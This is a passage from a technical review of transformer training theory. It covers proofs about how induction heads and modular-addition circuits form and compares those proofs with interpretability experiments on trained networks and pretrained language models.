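Two of the four weight blocks start with a slight preference for matching nodes. Without it, the outcome depends on how one defines the slope of ReLU at zero, and with the usual choice of 0 the backtracking head never becomes active. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model classified most kinds of search state correctly from about $t = 40$. States in which the current node also had an edge back to its parent took until about $t = 20{,}000$, because both heads add to the parent's score in those states.

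In the same experiment, with only 128 random relabellings per step, the weights moved far from the invariant set early in training but later returned to within 0.06% of it. With batches of at least 8,192, they stayed close throughout. This supports the idea that such sets can attract the weights during training, but again doesn't prove it.

Depth has clearer benefits for what these models can represent. Ma and Sojoudi proved that depth-first search on dense graphs requires a size (again heads times width times precision) of order $N^2$ with one layer, but only about $N\log N$ with two. A model with $k \geq 3$ layers can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps ahead, or 33 steps with eight layers. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

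| Work | Trained weights | Set by hand | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musat and colleagues | Merged key-query matrices in every layer, output matrix | Embeddings, value maps | Any point on the manifold |
| Yang and colleagues, goal to root | One key-query block | Value and output matrices, all other key-query blocks | Zero |
| Yang and colleagues, root to goal | Three key-query blocks in each of two heads | Value matrices with a different job for each head, output matrix, other key-query blocks | Zero |
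| Ma and Sojoudi | Two key-query blocks in each of two second-layer heads | Entire first layer, second layer's value and output matrices, readout | Small and symmetric, with a weak preference for matching |

Other proofs train more layers, but in stages. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), each layer needs just one gradient step, taken while all later layers are still zero. The step uses slightly more than $n^2$ examples for inputs of length $n$. The errors left by earlier layers are exponentially small, so they don't accumulate.

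The tasks also remain narrow. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) lists parity checks, state tracking and paths in binary trees among the earlier cases, and adds quadratic functions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning on a task that several algorithms, some more efficient than others, can solve with high reward, so a high reward alone doesn't show which algorithm the model has learned.

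### Replacing heads by a distribution

Mean-field theory treats a layer with very many heads as a probability distribution $\rho$ over head weights $\theta$, and describes training as the movement of this distribution instead of tracking each head. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty, 2026) uses this approach to prove global convergence for one attention layer.

The key is that the layer averages its heads. If $\Psi(\theta)$ is the contribution of a head with weights $\theta$, the output is

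$$\bar{x}(\rho) = \bar{x}_0 + \int \Psi(\theta)\, d\rho(\theta)$$

where $\bar{x}_0$ doesn't depend on the heads. Mixing two distributions therefore mixes their outputs in the same proportions. A convex loss, such as squared error, is then convex in $\rho$, even if it is far from convex in the weights of a single head.

Suppose a head contributes $uv$ and the target is 1. The heads $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both match the target, but averaging their weights gives $(0, 0)$, which contributes 0. Averaging the *distributions* instead gives a layer with half its heads of each kind, and its output is still 1.

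Convexity rules out bad local minima among mixtures, but gradient flow can't mix distributions freely. It has to move each head continuously, and if every head starts at $(0, 0)$, none of them moves. Liu and Herty therefore add random noise of strength $\beta$ to training, as well as weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Training then minimises

$$L(\rho) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int \|\theta\|^2\, d\rho + \beta\int \rho\log\rho\, d\theta$$

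The last term favours spread-out distributions and makes the minimiser unique. The gap between this quantity and its minimum shrinks exponentially if a log-Sobolev inequality holds throughout training. This condition plays much the same role as the PL inequality did for linear attention.

Strong enough weight decay ensures the condition, but the layer may then learn almost nothing. In the example with $uv$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \bar{x})^2$, a start with average output zero satisfies the condition only if $\lambda > 1$. With weight decay that strong and very little noise, training converges to the global minimum of the regularised loss, which is a distribution with all its heads near zero.

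Even where the minimum is good, the theorem does not identify an algorithm. The output depends only on the average of $\Psi$, so very different collections of heads can give the same predictions. The noise term selects one distribution of heads, but defines it only through an equation that contains the distribution itself. The result has no counterpart to the matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$, from which one could read off a step of gradient descent. As stated, the theorem also covers only a single fixed distribution of input tokens, so the trained output is one vector. The convexity argument extends to many prompts, but it still would not show how the layer turns a new prompt into an answer.

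With more layers, convexity fails. Suppose each of two layers adds $m$ times its input, where $m$ is the average over the same distribution of heads. An input of 1 becomes $(1 + m)^2$. If the target is 4, both $m = 1$ and $m = -3$ fit it exactly, but an equal mixture of the two distributions has $m = -1$ and outputs 0. For deep models, Liu and Herty prove convergence only from starting points where the loss is already small, and assume that a kernel describing how the output responds to the weights is well behaved nearby. It is still unknown whether deep transformers converge globally or whether depth creates bad local minima.

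## Comparing the proofs with circuits found in trained networks

The theorems about multilayer transformers cover small models with many weights fixed by hand, so they don't show what ordinary training does in an ordinary transformer. Induction heads are the best test case, because researchers found them in language models before anyone proved how they form. Modular addition is another test case, since researchers have reverse-engineered transformers that learned it and theorists have since derived part of the solution.

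### What to compare

Predicted weights can be compared with trained ones by expressing the matrices in terms of the model's own vectors for tokens and positions. Comparing the matrices entry by entry is unreliable because, in a transformer without normalisation layers, rotating the space of token vectors and adjusting every matrix to match would change nearly every entry but none of the model's outputs. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the vectors for two positions, then $(W^K p_i)^\top W^Q p_j$ measures how strongly position $j$ attends to position $i$, and the rotation doesn't change its value.

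Muşat and colleagues made this comparison for a standard two-layer transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions, trained with cross-entropy from random weights. In the first layer, the large scores linked each position to the one before it. In the second layer, they linked each token to copies of the same token, and the output matrix mapped each retrieved token to itself. Apart from some noise, the learned circuit matches the induction head in their theorem, although the theorem covers only a simplified model.

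Weights are one of five things to compare. The table gives the theorem's prediction for each, along with a reason for caution.

| Comparison | Prediction for an induction head | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Three numbers dominate: copying, matching and output | Small weights may also matter |
| Attention patterns | Labels attend to their items, and the query attends to the matching label | Different computations can produce the same pattern |
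| Order of emergence | Output, then matching, then copying | The order depends on when a part counts as formed |
| Scaling of emergence time | Proportional to the square of the number of pairs | In real text, longer prompts also contain more repetition |
| Disabling a part | Removing any of the three breaks the head | Spare heads may do the same job |

### The sudden improvement in language models

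*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. To find induction heads, the researchers used a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that the model couldn't rely on memorised phrases. They classed a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and made the model more likely to predict that token. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

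In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. The models also began to make the mistakes one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

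The one-layer model never improved in this way, which fits the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many respects, so Olsson and colleagues designed a more specific test. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, so the model didn't have to learn the copying step. With this change, one-layer models did improve suddenly, and deeper models improved earlier than before. Both results agree well with the theory. Kawata and colleagues' single layer could also learn to match once its embeddings included the previous token, and a circuit with one part already in place should leave its plateau sooner.

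In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints. They acknowledge that a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers, could explain both the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. Their measure of in-context learning covers any use of earlier text, which is broader than learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the latter depends mostly on a different set of heads.

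*What Survives the Reset* (2026) studies models that get a short first round of training on natural language before their main pretraining. In one such model, removing both previous-token heads lowered an induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01, so the two-layer structure of the proofs also exists in a deeper network. Transplanting just the induction circuit into a random network gave about 80% of the benefit of the full first round after 30 million words. But the first round's benefit was temporary, reducing perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 45% after 10 million words of pretraining and by only 1% after 300 million. A theorem that builds part of the circuit into the starting weights, as Nichani and colleagues' does, may therefore predict the right circuit but be wrong about its timing.

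### Which parts must form first

In Muşat and colleagues' theorem, the output weight grows first, so the model begins by favouring whatever is in the prompt. Several experiments found this stage. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer attention model with a classifier on top, using prompts with eight labelled items and 32 possible labels. The model first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%, and later learned to find the right one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), models trained on Markov chains began with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the prompt, and later switched rapidly to the frequencies of token pairs.

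The theorem's next result, that matching starts before copying, is harder to observe. Reddy tracked attention to the previous token in the first layer and attention to the correct label in the second. Both rose at the same time, when accuracy jumped. This is consistent with the theorem, because the weights pass the theorem's threshold of one half before attention visibly changes. Testing the order therefore requires examining the weights directly.

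To test whether an earlier stage was necessary for a later one, Reddy built a model of the induction head with only three attention parameters, one for attending to the previous token, one for matching, and one for attending to labels in general. The sudden transition still occurred when the last was fixed at zero, so the model doesn't need to learn to attend to labels first. The other two parameters, together with the classifier, reproduced all the effects of the training data that Reddy had found in the full network. These two correspond to $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in Muşat and colleagues' theorem, with the classifier in place of $\gamma$. Reddy chose them by studying a trained network. Muşat and colleagues also used trained weights to choose their three, although their symmetry argument had narrowed the candidates to 19.

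Reddy's experiments also support the 2026 theorem about memorisation and lookup. Repeating items within a prompt and increasing the number of classes to memorise both favoured lookup. If some training prompts had no guaranteed match for the query, the network always ended up memorising. This last result goes further than the theorem, which shows only that memorisation weakens the induction head's gradient.

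In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the training of a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in the second layer. Each prompt had two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third image to classify. The researchers fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and let the rest learn.

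A product of three weights shows what to expect. If all three start at 0.01 and the target is 1, gradient flow takes 99 units of time to get halfway. With one weight clamped at 1 it takes 4.6 units, and with two clamped it takes 0.7 and there is no plateau. Singh and colleagues proved that a similar model with three vectors starts near a saddle, and they used it to interpret their results:

| Clamped from the start | Still learning | Loss curve |
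|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First layer's attention | First layer's copying, matching, output | Almost the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching, output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Output | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Output | Smooth decline |
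| First layer and output | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

(These runs used only the strongest second-layer head.) The plateau therefore comes from three parts that slow each other down, the same three as in Muşat and colleagues' theorem. This is probably the best experimental support for the theorem's explanation of the delay.

The theorem leaves out some influences on timing. Singh and colleagues found that adding image classes slowed learning of the matching part, and adding labels slowed learning of the output part. The theorem assumes that items and labels are new random vectors in every prompt, so the number of classes or labels has no effect. The label result suggests that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder to learn.

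Most of the proofs also use single heads, so they can't show redundancy between heads. In the network with eight second-layer heads, removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head could solve 98% of the prompts without the other seven, and the other seven could do equally well without it. Removing one head can therefore fail to reveal its contribution if other heads duplicate it. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head, it still learned the task but took longer.

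### Predicting when the head forms

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the timing before training begins. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on web text with different batch sizes $B$ (the number of texts per update) and context lengths $C$, and added public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was about

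$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

The correlation between predicted and observed times, measured in training tokens, was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. This at least fits Muşat and colleagues' theorem, in which emergence times don't depend on the embedding dimension.

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The number of tokens depends strongly on the batch and context sizes, which helps explain why earlier studies placed the transition anywhere from 64 million to several billion tokens.

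The formula and Muşat and colleagues' theorem seem to conflict on the effect of context length. Doubling the context reduces the number of updates by about 35% according to the formula, but doubling the number of pairs quadruples the time in the theorem. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also puts more distractors between a token and its match. The theorem includes only the effect of the distractors, because it averages over all possible prompts and gives each prompt exactly one relevant pair. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that longer contexts delayed the transition in an artificial recall task, which is closer to the theorem's setting.

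A theorem about the population loss also can't predict the effect of a small batch, because it describes an infinitely large one. In the experiments, increasing the batch size beyond 128 changed the emergence time much less than increasing it up to 128 did. If the time eventually levels off, as Aoyama and colleagues suspect, the formula must fail for very large batches, where the theorem's conditions would apply.

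To separate the effects of repetition, they generated text with realistic word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is the chance that a repeated token has the same successor as before. Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Heads always formed at a frequency of 0.1 if reliability was at least 0.3, but never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even at a frequency of 0.9. This fits the gradient for matching, which increases attention to an earlier successor only if that successor is likely to appear again.

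In Muşat and colleagues' model, induction heads form reliably even though items and labels are unrelated outside the prompt. One result from Aoyama and colleagues is difficult to reconcile with this theory. When only the added repetition linked neighbouring tokens in the training text, no induction heads formed by their main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures did show partial induction-like behaviour in some of these runs, so the discrepancy may come partly from how Aoyama and colleagues define a head, but nobody has resolved it.

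### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as on a clock face, where $9 + 5 = 2$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and reverse-engineered its algorithm. The model represents each number by its position on several circles. On a circle with frequency $\omega = 2\pi k/113$, the number $a$ becomes $(\cos\omega a, \sin\omega a)$. The attention and feed-forward layers then multiply these coordinates to add the angles, using identities such as

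$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

Finally, the model scores each possible answer $c$ by summing $\cos\omega(a+b-c)$ over the frequencies $\omega$. The sum is largest at the right answer. With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers would be only about 0.2% below the right one, so the model combines a few frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues checked this and found that the weights were concentrated on five frequencies. Removing those frequencies destroyed the model's accuracy, while removing the others did not. They also found that the algorithm developed gradually during training, well before the sudden improvement on unseen sums, so here too a sudden change in performance hid slower changes in the weights.

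Zhong, Liu and colleagues later found networks that use the same circles differently (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock, because it adds angles. To add 9 and 5 on a circle with 12 numbers, it adds their angles, 270° and 150°. The sum, 420°, is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points. Here it lies in the direction 210°, on a line through the centre of the circle. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this same line, so the line identifies the answer. But the midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre itself, which lies on every such line and so reveals nothing. In general, the pizza's score for an answer is

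$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

so its confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, whereas the clock's does not. Several frequencies together solve the problem, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

Transformers with uniform attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention could learn the clock algorithm. Small changes in the architecture or training settings could switch which one was learned, and some networks ran several circuits in parallel. Fourier features in a network's weights therefore don't show which algorithm it runs, and one also has to check whether its scores depend on $a - b$.

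Why does training choose these features in the first place? Recent analyses answer this for two-layer networks without attention. Take a neuron that adds a weight $\theta[a]$ for one number to the weight $\theta[b]$ for the other, squares the sum, and contributes it to answer $c$ with the weight $\xi[c]$. Any set of input weights is a sum of waves with amplitudes $\alpha_k$ and phases $\phi_k$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives gradient flow for these waves. Apart from small error terms, the output weights follow

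$$\frac{d\xi[c]}{dt} = p\sum_k \alpha_k^2 \cos(\omega_k c + 2\phi_k)$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Each frequency in the input weights strengthens only the same frequency in the output weights, with twice the phase. Trained networks show both patterns. The frequencies separate because the gradient for $c$ sums over all pairs with $a + b = c$, which is a convolution, and the Fourier transform turns convolutions into ordinary products. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace this to the data, whose relevant statistics are cyclic shifts. The Fourier transform diagonalises these, so the frequencies evolve almost independently.

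The same equations suggest why a neuron ends up with one frequency instead of a mixture. Once the phases match, the output amplitude $\beta_k$ and the input amplitude $\alpha_k$ obey, while they are small,

$$\frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = p\,\alpha_k^2, \qquad \frac{d\alpha_k}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha_k\beta_k$$

This growth is faster than exponential, as it was for attention heads with separate keys and queries. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start with output amplitudes of 0.010 and 0.009, and each input amplitude is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. By the time the stronger frequency grows large, the weaker one's output amplitude has only reached about 0.09. Small differences in the starting weights therefore determine each neuron's frequency, and different random seeds produce networks with different frequencies.

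*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) also predicts the order in which a network learns frequencies. Its two-layer network receives each number as a shifted copy of a fixed pattern. When the pattern was made of three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned one frequency at a time, strongest first, with a plateau before each. If each number is its own token, as in Nanda and colleagues' task, all the frequencies are equally strong, so the data gives no such order.

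These analyses explain the Fourier features better than the choice between clock and pizza, which depends on a detail of the simplified model. If a network uses the same input weights for both numbers, then adding up neurons with evenly spread phases gives the score

$$\cos^2\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

which is essentially the pizza. With separate input weights for $a$ and $b$, as in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, the dependence on $a - b$ can cancel across neurons, leaving the clock's score. Simplifying the model can therefore decide the algorithm before training begins. None of these analyses includes attention, so they don't show which circuit a transformer should learn.

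### When training beats the construction

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied sequences in which each token depends on the token $k$ steps back. The transition probabilities are fixed, but $k$ changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer $k$ from the prompt. Nichani and colleagues had instead varied the transition probabilities and kept the links between positions fixed.

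D'Angelo and colleagues built a three-layer transformer by hand to do this. For every token, the first layer compares the token's probabilities under each candidate $k$ and rescales them to sum to one. The second layer averages the results over the prompt, and the third attends to the token at the distance with the highest average. Suppose a sequence uses two letters, $k$ is 1 or 2, and each letter has a 90% chance of repeating the one $k$ steps back. In *ababab*, the rescaled probabilities from the third letter onwards are 0.9 for $k = 2$ and 0.1 for $k = 1$. In *aaaaaa*, both are 0.5, so the prompt contains no evidence about which $k$ is correct.

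They also trained three-layer transformers from scratch on sequences of 128 tokens. With enough heads in the second layer, the trained models predicted as well as the hand-built one. Their attention patterns were nearly identical to the hand-built model's in the first and third layers. In the second layer the patterns were similar but not the same, probably because there are many ways to add up the evidence.

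The hand-built model doesn't match trained models when the second layer has only one head. It has to skip most of the evidence because neighbouring tokens store their results in overlapping places. With three candidate distances, it can use about 42 of the 125 available tokens. Trained models did better, so they must combine the evidence more efficiently. D'Angelo and colleagues couldn't work out how from the attention patterns, and they describe the solution as non-interpretable.

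If they had compared only attention patterns, they might have concluded that the trained models ran a version of their algorithm, since the first and third layers still behaved as expected. The difference in accuracy showed that this explanation was incomplete. A hand-built circuit shows the minimum an architecture can do, and training may find something better. Their paper proves that the construction exists, but not that training converges to it. Even the claim that the construction eventually picks the right distance is proved only in special cases, such as when there are two candidate distances.

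The one-head result also shows a limit of disentangled transformers, which store every piece of information separately. The ordinary transformers performed almost optimally with embeddings of as few as 64 dimensions for 128 positions, which is too few to store everything separately, so proofs that rule out overlap can't describe these solutions.

### Do pretrained language models run gradient descent?

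Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the literature confuses two hypotheses. The weaker hypothesis is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The stronger one is that this equivalence holds for any model pretrained on natural data and for any well-defined task. The constructions and regression experiments support only the weaker hypothesis, because they use hand-set weights or models trained on the same kind of prompts they are tested on.

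Shen and colleagues then looked for signs of gradient descent in real language models. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction, scaled up to LLaMA-7B, would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. In GPT-J, in-context accuracy on a news classification task stayed roughly constant during part of training while the weights kept changing, so the ability doesn't depend on one particular setting of the weights.

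These two objections are weak for reasons found in the theory itself. Rotating the space of token vectors turns a sparse matrix into a dense one without changing what the model computes. Muşat and colleagues' trained induction head showed its simple structure only after they expressed the weights in terms of tokens and positions. Von Oswald and colleagues also pointed out that many different weights implement the same gradient step, so the weights can change while the algorithm stays the same.

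The order of the examples is a more serious problem, because a gradient step on a batch gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues presented eight examples to LLaMA-7B in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably, more than they did after fine-tuning on the examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. The one-layer theorem describes a sum over examples that ignores their positions, so it cannot fully describe what LLaMA does. At most, LLaMA might combine such a sum with other computations that depend on order.

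Shen and colleagues also compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on them. They used four text classification tasks and up to eight examples, with up to 200 fine-tuning passes over those examples. The prompted and fine-tuned models differed in accuracy and shared few of their ten most likely tokens. Fine-tuning needed many more examples to do well. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

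This comparison is weaker evidence about the theory than it seems. The theorems concern one or a few steps of gradient descent on a small linear model inside the network, whereas fine-tuning takes many steps on the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, which is closer to the construction. But they still used the language-modelling loss instead of an inner regression loss, and they acknowledge that they could not search all the places where an inner model might be. A small overlap also does not rule out gradient descent, because two copies of LLaMA fine-tuned by gradient descent on the same task with different settings usually had a small overlap with each other too.

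More broadly, the theorists defend simple models as a starting point. Simon and colleagues compare solvable models to the hydrogen atom, but they don't claim that these models already describe large ones. This defence is reasonable, but it means accepting Shen and colleagues' main point, that evidence from models trained on regression prompts can't establish what pretraining on text produces. Shen and colleagues accept that their own stronger hypothesis may be too strong, and suggest restricting it to certain tasks or numbers of examples.

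A hypothesis restricted to a single task would be easier to test. Researchers could look in a pretrained model's activations for the weight vector of an inner linear model, change that vector, and check whether the predictions change as a gradient step would require. This would test the proposed mechanism directly, unlike comparing the model with a fine-tuned copy.
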